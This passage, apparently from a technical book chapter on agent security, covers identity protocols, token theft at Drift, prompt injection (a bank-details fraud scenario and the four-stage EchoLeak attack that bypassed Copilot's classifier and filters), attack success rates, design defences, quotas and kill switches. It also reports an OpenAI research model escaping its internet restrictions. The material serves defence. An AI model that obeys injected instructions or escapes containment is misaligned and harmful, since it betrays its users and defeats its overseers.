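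When a merchant has no prior relationship with an agent's operator, a signed web request can at least identify the operator. The operator publishes its public keys on its own website. Its agent signs each request and includes the address of the keys, which the merchant downloads to check the signature. The signature format, HTTP Message Signatures, has been a proposed Internet standard since 2024. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth formed in 2025 to standardise how automated visitors use it. In the group's early drafts, the signature must cover the name of the site but need not cover the content of the request. A merchant that wants proof of the quantity ordered must therefore require a signature that also covers the content.

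Such a signature might prove that a request came from a large AI company's shopping agent, but it would not identify the customer who sent the agent or show that the customer wanted to buy anything.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is a shared format that agents use to give each other work. The manufacturer's sales agent would publish an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, its web address, the tasks it can do and the ways a caller may authenticate. A customer's agent reads the card, obtains the required credential and sends its request. The manufacturer can sign the card so that customers can detect a forged or altered copy. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it reached version 1.0 in 2026.

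An A2A agent card is the owner's own description of the agent. Its signature proves who published it, not that the agent does the work well or handles data safely. A2A relies on existing methods such as OAuth and mutual TLS to authenticate callers. It gives two agents a common way to discover which method to use, but each organisation still has to decide whom to trust.

In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, a mandate is a signed record of a user's instructions for a purchase. If the user is present, they sign the exact contents and price of the basket. If the agent will buy later by itself, the user signs limits in advance. The merchant can check the purchase against what the user signed and keep the mandate in case of a dispute.

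If the purchasing manager had signed a basket of 200 bearings, the supplier could reject an order for 2,000 even if the agent's signature on it was valid. Limits signed in advance give less protection, because any purchase within them passes. AP2 is an industry specification, not an Internet standard, and its first version focused on card payments. Companies that buy on credit and pay by invoice would need something similar for purchase orders.

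Once the manufacturer has recognised a customer's agent, it can treat the agent much like an extranet user. The manufacturer issues its own access token, which lets the agent read the spare-parts catalogue and that customer's orders. It also records every call with the customer's reference number so that the two organisations can later match their logs. If the manufacturer answers with an agent of its own, that agent should have access only to the same catalogue and orders. If it could also read the finance system, a persuasive request could lead it to disclose another customer's discount.

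### Tool servers as outside parties

A tool server run by another company is an outside party, although companies often think of it as part of the agent because installing it may take only a line in a settings file. The server receives internal data and sends text back into the agent's context. A currency-conversion tool needs the amount of an order, but not the supplier's name or the manager's token.

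MCP uses OAuth to control access to tool servers on the web. When an agent first sends a request without a token, the tool server refuses it and returns the location of its authorisation details. The agent then requests a token from the authorisation server and specifies the tool server in a `resource` field. The authorisation server issues a token with the tool server as its audience, and the tool server must reject any token with a different audience. This prevents the operator of the currency tool from using a token it has received to access the finance system.

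Since June 2025 the MCP specification has also forbidden servers to pass a client's token through to another service, which Kasselman and colleagues warn against too. The server must use a separate token for that service. If a delivery-tracking tool forwarded the agent's token to the freight company, the company would have to accept a token issued for somebody else and could not tell the tool from the agent in its records. A thief could also use a token stolen from one service to get into another through the tool.

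These rules apply only where developers follow them, and authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the agent's machine usually takes its credentials from that machine's settings. Implementations can also have ordinary bugs. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP and bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Vendors had released fixes for the five flaws that the firm publicly identified, but many of those it reported privately were still unfixed in late November.

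The ban on passing tokens through also means that tool servers must protect the tokens of their own that they keep for other services. One server may hold such tokens for hundreds of customers at once.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent for company websites from the sales-software firm Salesloft. In 2025 it held OAuth tokens for customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their sales contacts and support cases. Drift received a token each time a customer connected it to their account.

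Google's threat intelligence team reported in August 2025 that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August. The attackers searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. Investigators hired by Salesloft found that the attackers had been in the company's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens from it.

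The attackers used valid tokens that Salesforce had issued to Drift, an application each customer had approved, so they didn't have to break into Salesforce or steal a customer's password. Audience restrictions would not have stopped them, because they used the tokens at the service that had issued them. Binding the tokens to a key would have worked only if Drift had kept the key somewhere the attackers couldn't use it.

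Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. A website chat agent needs to record a visitor's name and may need to look up an existing contact, but it rarely needs to export years of support cases. Google advised companies to restrict connected applications' permissions and the network addresses they could connect from. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the data theft began. The attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read email in a small number of Google accounts, and Google then told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

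Cloudflare, an Internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims. Its customers had pasted credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Because the support cases contained credentials, permission to read them also gave access to other systems, which no OAuth scope could have shown.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

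In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under a programme that rewards researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. The *Washington Post* obtained a draft of Cathedral's report. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its agents found ways into internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software, and took less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

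Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records, but said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software but failed. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes a representative as saying that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access the same day. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s story, reports that Anthropic disabled the business software until its vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

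Cathedral called the intrusion a warning to every American company. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the software company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post* and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He told the paper that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone, a comment also reported in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026).

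Neither side has named the vendors or described the flaws, so it is impossible to judge whether shorter-lived tokens or narrower permissions would have kept the agents out, or whether the business software needed the access it had. The accounts agree that the company withstood several days of direct attack before the agents got in through software it had bought for routine administration.

### Text in both directions

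The old rules for extranets work well for much of this access, whether it involves tool servers or partners' agents. Drift was dangerous because it was an outside party with broad internal access, which is a familiar risk.

Rules that control connections assume that a party without an account on a system can't affect it. A supplier's salesperson who logs in to the manufacturer's order screen sees only that screen. The salesperson can also send an email, but a human buyer reads it and decides what to do. If an AI purchasing agent reads the email instead, the text enters the same context as the stock level, the budget and the standing instructions. The email might then lead the model to call the finance system, on which the supplier has no account. The supplier may not intend any harm, and the text may have come from someone else who knew that an agent would read it.

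A firewall usually lets in replies to requests from inside the company, because the company chose to make those requests. For an agent, such a reply is one way an outside party can influence what it does, because the reply enters the agent's context. The agent also uses that context to write its next message. If the context includes a budget from the finance system, the budget can influence what the agent writes to a supplier, even if the supplier has no connection to that system.

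The manufacturer can limit the exchange to fixed fields, such as part number, price and delivery date. This works for routine orders, but the agent can't understand a supplier who writes that the bearing is out of production and suggests another. Keeping the maximum price out of the agent's context is safer still, but if the manager asks the agent to negotiate, it needs both that limit and the supplier's latest offer in its context.

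## Manipulation of an authorised agent through what it reads

An attacker may be able to misuse the purchasing agent through a prompt injection in an email, a web page or a tool result, if the model follows the injected instructions as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need the agent's key, its token or an account at the manufacturer.

An agent can be manipulated through what it reads because its language model receives the whole context as one sequence of text. Developers mark which parts are standing instructions, which came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train models to give tool results no authority. But the separation depends on this training, which sometimes fails. Databases had a similar problem when text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, but current language models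 have no equally strict separation.

Authentication, authorisation and accounting apply to the request the agent makes after reading the text. They establish that the agent sent the request and was allowed to send it for this user, and they record what happened, but they don't check why the model chose that request. The user may not notice the attack either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5 often carried out the injected instruction as if it were a necessary step of the job, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

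### A change of bank details

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the purchasing agent to read the week's supplier emails and update the supplier records. The clerk, unlike the purchasing manager, is allowed to edit these records. A thief has taken over the mailbox of a salesperson at the bearing supplier and sent one of the emails from it. The email announces a new phone number and contains hidden text that leads the model to replace the supplier's bank account with the thief's. The agent makes both changes and reports that the records are up to date. Two weeks later, the manufacturer pays a genuine invoice for 4,000 euros into the thief's account.

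| Control | Does it stop the change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | No | The agent's certificate is genuine, and so is the mailbox that sent the email |
| Role | No | The clerk and the agent may both edit supplier records |
| Task permission | Only if it excludes bank details | The agent can't update the records without permission to edit them |
| Data-flow rule | Yes | The account number came from an email, and the rule doesn't accept emails as a source for payment details |
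| Destination limit at the egress gateway | No | The agent writes to the company's own finance system, and the money leaves later in an ordinary payment |

The attack would have failed during the manager's bearing order, because the manager can't edit supplier records. For the clerk's task, the company could allow changes to phone numbers and addresses but not to bank accounts. But when a supplier does change banks and the clerk asks the agent to update the account, the task permission has to allow it, and a thief can exploit that permission with an email that arrives the same day.

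A data-flow rule depends on where each value came from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent make a permitted choice and information with the authority to change what is permitted. In their example, a trusted directory can supply the address of an approved recipient, but an instruction in a document to copy in somebody else does not make that person an approved recipient. Similarly, the supplier's email is evidence that someone wants to change the account, but it is not an approval. The finance system could require an authorised employee to confirm a new account number with the supplier before accepting it, though this would also delay genuine changes.

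### Private data, outside text and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent the "lethal trifecta": the agent can reach private data, it reads text an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. The purchasing agent meets all three when it looks up the budget, reads a supplier's email and writes a reply.

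Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Without access to the budget, the agent can't disclose it. If the agent reads nothing from outside, the attacker can't instruct it. If the agent can't send anything out, an attacker can still use it to mislead the clerk, but the data stays inside the company. Someone configuring an agent can therefore prevent the theft without predicting what an attack will look like. An agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because even loading an image can send data in the web address.

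The bank-details attack falls outside this analysis because the thief needs no private data and the agent sends nothing out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is broader. It also counts the ability to change something, alongside the ability to communicate, and access to sensitive systems, alongside access to private data. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of the three properties. The purchasing agent has all three while it works for the clerk, so somebody would have to supervise it.

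### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the researchers considered it the first known attack on an AI agent that required no action from the victim.

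The attack had four stages:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the model.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary business question. Copilot looked for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential data from its context into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, as an image, and the data reached the attacker.

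Microsoft already had defences at several of these points. It ran a classifier, a program that estimates whether a text is an attack, but the attacker could get past it by wording the email as if it were meant for a person. The attack also got around a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*). A third defence limited which sites could supply images, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft service that would forward the request.

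Copilot's access controls didn't prevent the theft, because Copilot retrieved only documents that the employee was allowed to see. The controls didn't govern whether an outsider's email could affect what Copilot did with those documents. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers argue that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. Accounts of the fix don't explain which stage it blocked. Copilot still has to combine email from outsiders with internal documents to do its job, so the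 fix can't have removed all three conditions. Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products.

### Measured success rates

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts, how freely the attacker could change the attack after each failure, and the defences in place. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives all three. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) also gives them for models from Google and others. The table counts a scenario as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

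| Model and setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Broken without added defences | Broken with added defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | Trained in advance on the same scenarios | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer screen | Trained in advance on the same scenarios | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | Attacks found by testing an older model | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
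| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated tool use | Adapts after each attempt | Up to 320 | 34 of 100 | Not tested |

The results in these rows depend heavily on the setting. An earlier Claude model resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, so The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was reasonable for browser agents. But in the coding test, the attacker broke all 40 scenarios against that earlier model, even with added defences. Readers can't use the rows to rank the models, because the scenarios and attackers differ.

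Fixed collections of attacks give the lowest success rates. The security firm Gray Swan gathered 1,804 attacks from public competitions, and 15 attempts from this collection succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 running without defences specific to prompt injection. The rate for the best model from another company was 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These figures go out of date quickly. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% at first and 4.8% after the collection had grown by 670 attacks, although changes in the test settings may account for part of the increase.

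Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared seven models on 1,024 web tasks. The original attacks succeeded on at most 4% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise each one and try up to 64 times, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, as the bank-details attack does, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

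An attack's success also depends on the model the attacker uses. Kurakin and colleagues used 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack against Gemini 4 Argon, they broke almost none of the scenarios in 150 attempts. When Argon attacked itself, it broke 13% of the scenarios in 150 attempts and 34% by the end. Argon also broke 99% of the scenarios against each of three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). Each attack tried to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so the test measured whether a model followed instructions in outside text, not whether it would recognise and refuse a harmful action.

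Attacks are also harder to resist when their goal resembles the user's task. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), standard attacks on simulated workplaces succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.3% of cases within three tries. Attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's request succeeded in 32.4% of cases, but in only 5.7% when that result was openly harmful. A wrong bank account in a batch of supplier updates is close to the clerk's request and doesn't look harmful to anyone who doesn't know the right number.

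To see why attempts matter, suppose that each one succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In late 2025, a single strong attack on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If repeated attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others, and repetition helps little against those.

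Anthropic argues that its coding and computer-use tests deliberately favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This is a fair reason not to read 38 of 40 as a forecast, but it is weaker for an agent that reads email from anyone and whose operator doesn't look for failed attacks. Vendors also choose how to present their results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for reporting weaker protection against prompt injection beneath a reassuring headline, and found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

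In the coding test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's safeguards automatically sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because they appeared to concern cyber-security. All the successful attacks were against the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that had approved an agent because of its model might therefore not know which model had read the email.

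### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in tool results, which is the main reason the success rates of fixed attacks have fallen so far. They can also put filters around the model. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a second classifier can then block a dangerous tool call. Microsoft uses spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

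Neither approach needs rules from the customer, and both work on tasks that nobody planned for. But they only lower the probability that an attack succeeds. In the coding test, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore stop very few attackers who can try 200 times, though they would stop most who try once.

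A filter has to recognise an attack, but an email about new bank details looks the same whether it is genuine or fraudulent. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences probably shouldn't rely only on strengthening the model.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, limits what an attack can do even if a model believes the text. It uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program for the task. For the clerk's request, the program might be:

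```python
for email in supplier_emails(week="current"):
    phone = extract(email, "new phone number")
    update_supplier(email.supplier, phone=phone)
```

The second model extracts a value from the email. It has no tools, so it can only return that value. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and records the source of every value. Before each tool call, it checks the values against the company's rules.

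The thief's hidden text never reaches the model that writes the program, so it can't add a line that changes the bank account. If the clerk had asked for account numbers too, the program would already contain such a line, and the rule about the source of account numbers would have to block the change. The second model can still return a false phone number, because CaMeL restricts where a value may go but doesn't check whether it is true.

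If CaMeL's rules are right and its interpreter works, no wording in the email can cause a forbidden call, however many times the attacker tries. But CaMeL also causes some legitimate tasks to fail. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL has particular trouble with tasks whose next step depends on what a message says. A request to "do whatever the supplier's email asks" can't become a fixed program before anyone has read the email, and it would also give an attacker the most control.

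### Labels on data

FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time, but attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other records who may see the data. As with the labelled notes in a shared memory, code outside the model attaches the labels, and data combined from several sources gets the stricter label of each kind:

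trust(result) = lowest trust of any input

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

Suppose the agent's context contains a supplier's email and a budget that only the purchasing manager may see. Anything the model then writes is labelled as untrusted and visible only to the manager. One rule prevents the agent from sending that text to the supplier. Another prevents it from changing a bank account, because untrusted text may have influenced the decision. The same labels always give the same decision, however persuasive the email is.

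Restrictions accumulate as the agent reads. After it has read one outside email, everything it does for the rest of the task is treated as untrusted, even work unrelated to the email. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping some tool results outside the model's context. The model receives only a name for the stored result, which it can pass to another tool without reading the result itself. If the next step depends on the content, a separate model can read it and return a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no.

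Even a one-word answer can be dangerous. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release. The answer can determine whether confidential data leaves the company, so the system has to check both the form of the answer and the source's authority to give it.

A company can also use a much simpler version of this idea, in which the agent loses permissions once it reads outside text. Kenneth Biba described such a rule for computer systems in the 1970s, under which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust. The purchasing agent might start with permission to edit supplier records and lose it on opening the first email. This needs only one label for the whole session. It would have stopped the thief, but also the clerk's task, because the agent had to read the emails to update the records. The rule suits agents that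 can finish their sensitive work before reading outside text, or that can pass a few fixed fields to a fresh session. If the agent passes on a summary of the email, the attacker's instruction may survive in the summary, so the new session needs the same restrictions.

Zhou and Zhang describe later systems that extend both designs. Multi-CaMeL connects several agents and sends trusted instructions and outside data between them through separate channels. GAAP keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed, so that a restriction lasts from one task to the next. Two other systems address the problem of unfinished tasks. Prudentia looks for a plan that complies with the rules before it asks the user for an exception, and APPA can continue a blocked task in an isolated branch.

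LLMbda mathematically defines how labels spread through conversations and generated code, and gives computer-checked proofs about noninterference. In its strictest form, noninterference means that changing a secret can't change anything an outsider sees. If the manufacturer's maximum price were 24 euros instead of 23, every email to the supplier would have to stay the same. That would prevent even the leak through order quantities, but the agent couldn't negotiate, because it couldn't use its limit to decide whether to accept an offer. Practical systems therefore need exceptions, and someone has to decide which ones are safe.

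All of these methods depend on correct labels. If the code around the email tool marks messages from known suppliers as trusted, the thief's email gets that label too, because it comes from a known supplier's mailbox.

### The comparison with phishing

Replacing an agent with an employee wouldn't remove the risk, because people fall for the same fraud. A message that redirects a supplier's payments is a common form of business email compromise. Victims reported about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise to the FBI in 2024. Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a California health system over eight months, and by the end more than half had clicked on at least one link. These figures can't be compared directly with the success rates of attacks on agents, because an employee who clicks on a link hasn't necessarily lost a payment.

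According to OpenAI guidance from March 2026, cited by the security vendor Penligent, the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering (the manipulation of people) more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. OpenAI advises designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do little damage.

The main difference between deceiving an agent and deceiving an accounts clerk is that an attacker can practise on a similar agent first. Anyone can rent access to a widely used model, build something like the manufacturer's agent and test thousands of emails on it without alerting the manufacturer. An attacker can only test emails on the clerk directly, and the clerk might mention a strange one to a colleague, who would then be more careful.

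Copies of a model share its weaknesses. If a phishing email deceives 2% of the people who read it, it will deceive about ten of a company's 500 employees. If the company also has 500 agents running on one model, an email that works on the attacker's test copy may work on most of them. Using several models would only partly help. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker broke 28% of the tasks on all seven models, although it developed the attacks for each model separately.

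Shared software helps defenders too. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once, whereas no company can correct a weakness in all its employees overnight. An agent also doesn't get tired when invoices pile up at the end of the month.

Because staff may miss a false invoice, companies commonly require someone to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before changing its bank account. This rule works whether an employee or the purchasing agent believed the email. But the thief's email also contained a new phone number, which the agent saved in the supplier's record, so an employee who calls that number to confirm the new account will reach the thief. The finance system therefore has to record that the number came from an unconfirmed email and block its use for confirming anything else in that email.

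## Machine speed: quotas, revocation and human approval

A purchasing agent that believes a fraudulent email can act on it hundreds of times before anyone notices. The number of actions it completes before the company stops it is:

actions before a stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until a person or a monitoring program detects it. Decision time is how long the company then takes to order a stop, and propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every system the agent uses.

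Suppose these add up to 300 seconds. In that time, an agent that makes five calls a second completes 1,500 calls, while an employee who acts every 30 seconds completes 10. A quota of 100 calls an hour would stop the agent after 20 seconds. The employee would take 50 minutes to reach it.

### OpenAI's stopping times

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system for stopping or pausing jobs on the company's research infrastructure, such as training and evaluation runs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that OpenAI handles the models it offers to customers separately, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly a customer's purchasing agent would stop.

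Each time a research job asks for more model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. The monitoring system can stop a job by sending its identifier to Control Room, which makes the job's next check fail. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching earlier authorisations, and caching also causes the stale permissions in a company's own systems. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns.

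An agent making five calls a second can make 175 calls in 35 seconds. Detecting a problem and deciding how to respond can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. At five calls a second, an agent could complete 18,000 calls in that hour. The monitoring also used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

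An attempt to stop an agent can also fail. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got around the restrictions on its Internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An agent making five calls a second would make 45,000 more calls in that time.

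### Quotas from prepaid telephones

A quota works even if nobody has detected a problem, and telephone companies have long used quotas for prepaid customers. Ordinary accounting, such as the Start and Stop records for nemo's login, reports use only after the service has begun, but a prepaid service has to check the customer's balance before it starts. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (RFC 8506; Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019) is the current Internet standards-track specification for doing this with Diameter, the successor to RADIUS.

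The equipment that delivers the service requests units from a credit-control server, which can be minutes, bytes or money. The server reserves them from the customer's account and grants them to the equipment. When the customer has used them, the equipment reports the amount and requests more. The server deducts what the customer used and reserves more units. When the service ends, the server releases any unused units.

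The manufacturer could run its agent the same way, with a gateway in front of the agent's tools and a server that holds the budget. For example, the agent might be allowed 250 calls a day, which the gateway requests from the server 100 at a time.

| Report from the gateway | Calls deducted | Calls reserved | Calls still free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to start | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| It has used 100 calls | 100 | 100 | 50 |
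| It has used another 100 | 100 | 50, marked as final | 0 |
| It has finished, after 20 more | 20 | 0 | 30 |

Once a customer has used the final units, Diameter equipment can end the service, redirect the customer or restrict access. Similarly, the gateway could stop the agent, refer it to someone who can approve more calls, or let it keep reading but block it from placing orders.

The size of each grant affects how quickly the company can stop the agent. If the server decides to refuse further grants, the gateway can still let through the calls it already has. A grant of 10 calls instead of 100 leaves less to misuse, but a busy gateway would have to contact the server every two seconds. The server can also set a validity time, after which the equipment must report back and ask again even if it has units left. The number of calls after the decision is then at most:

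min(calls left in the grant, action rate × time left on the grant)

If a grant is valid for 10 seconds and the agent makes five calls a second, it can make at most 50 calls after the decision, even if the grant allows 100. The gateway can request its next grant early so that the agent doesn't have to wait.

The operator also chooses what happens if the gateway can't reach the server. A telephone company may prefer to let a call continue and risk losing a few cents. Stopping is usually safer for an agent that can place orders.

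The manufacturer needs separate budgets for calls, records and money, because an agent limited to 100 searches could still retrieve a million records if each search returned 10,000. The number of records a search will return isn't known in advance, so the gateway can reserve the largest number the search allows and then return the unused part to the budget. Similarly, when a price may rise during a session, Bertz and colleagues have the server treat every unit as if the customer will use it at the higher price.

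Diameter can also combine several services in one credit pool. Each service has a multiplier *M*, based on its price, and the equipment counts the units used, *C*. The pool of *S* units runs out when:

*C*₁*M*₁ + *C*₂*M*₂ + … + *C*ₙ*M*ₙ ≥ *S*

A company could base the multipliers on risk instead. If a stock query counts as 1, opening a supplier record as 5 and placing an order as 100, then 150 queries, 30 records and 3 orders would use up a pool of 600. The agent could divide its work among the three as the task required. But it could also place six orders if it did nothing else, so the company would still need a separate limit on orders.

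### Many agents drawing on one budget

Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of 5,000 euros and each has an order to place for 4,000. If both check the balance at the same moment, both find enough money and place their orders, spending 8,000 euros in total. Fifty agents doing this at once could spend 200,000 euros, even if each followed the rule that an order must not exceed the balance it reads.

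Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, point out that two simultaneous requests can defeat a payment limit in this way. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system for authorising payments. Their system reserves the money before it issues a single-use credential for the payment. The reservation is atomic, which means that no other request can come between checking the balance and reducing it. In a database, one command can do both:

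```sql
UPDATE budget
SET available = available - 4000
WHERE name = 'purchasing' AND available >= 4000;
```

The database handles such commands on the same row one at a time. After the first agent's command, 1,000 euros remain. That is too little for the second agent's order, so the second command changes nothing and the gateway refuses the order.

Human buyers can make the same mistake, but they rarely check a balance within the same fraction of a second. Such collisions are likely when a company starts 50 agents on one job. The company could prevent them by dividing the budget among the agents in advance, but each would then get 100 euros, and none could place a 4,000-euro order even if the other 49 spent nothing. Bertz and colleagues describe many small reservations on one account as credit fragmentation, and recommend shared pools partly to avoid it.

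The server also has to recognise repeated requests. If its reply gets lost, the gateway may send the request again, and the server would otherwise reserve the money twice. A unique number on each request lets the server detect the repeat and return its earlier reply. If the supplier's portal doesn't respond, the gateway shouldn't release the 4,000 euros until it has confirmed that the supplier has not accepted the order.

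### Changing access during a session

A permission is harder to withdraw once the system that enforces it has received its instructions. In the original RADIUS protocol, the central server responded to requests from access servers but could not contact them later. As Ruckus' *RADIUS dynamic authorizations* explains, a session ended only when the user or device logged out, and an administrator could not change the policies already in force.

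Makers of access servers had begun to fix this with an extension that was already in use when Chiba (2003) described it in *Dynamic Authorization Extensions to RADIUS*. The later version of that document, RFC 5176 (Chiba, 2008), defines two kinds of request to the access server. A Disconnect-Request ends a session, and a Change-of-Authorization request changes what the user may do while the session continues. An administrator could therefore cut nemo off in the middle of a session, or leave nemo connected with access to fewer machines. RFC 5176 treats each service provided to a user as a separate session, and one user can have several at a time. If each of an agent's tasks were a separate session, an administrator could stop one while the others continued.

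RADIUS works well for this when the organisation controls the access server. The purchasing agent also uses other companies' systems, which need a common way to report such changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides one by letting one service send another a security event token, a signed message about an event affecting a user, device or session. The two services agree beforehand on which events to send, about whom and by what method (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events, such as a revoked session or a change to the information in a token.

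Suppose the manufacturer finds at 12:40 that its agent is placing strange orders. It could send the supplier this message:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://portal.supplier.example",
  "jti": "7c1d90ae",
  "iat": 1796474400,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "uri",
    "uri": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent"
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
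      "initiating_entity": "admin",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Unusual orders" },
      "event_timestamp": 1796474400
    }
  }
}
```

The supplier's portal checks the signature and ends the agent's session. An example in the OpenID Foundation's CAEP specification (2025) identifies a user, a device and an organisation together. The manufacturer could likewise name both the agent and the manager, so the agent could keep working for other people. The specification also covers access by "robotic users".

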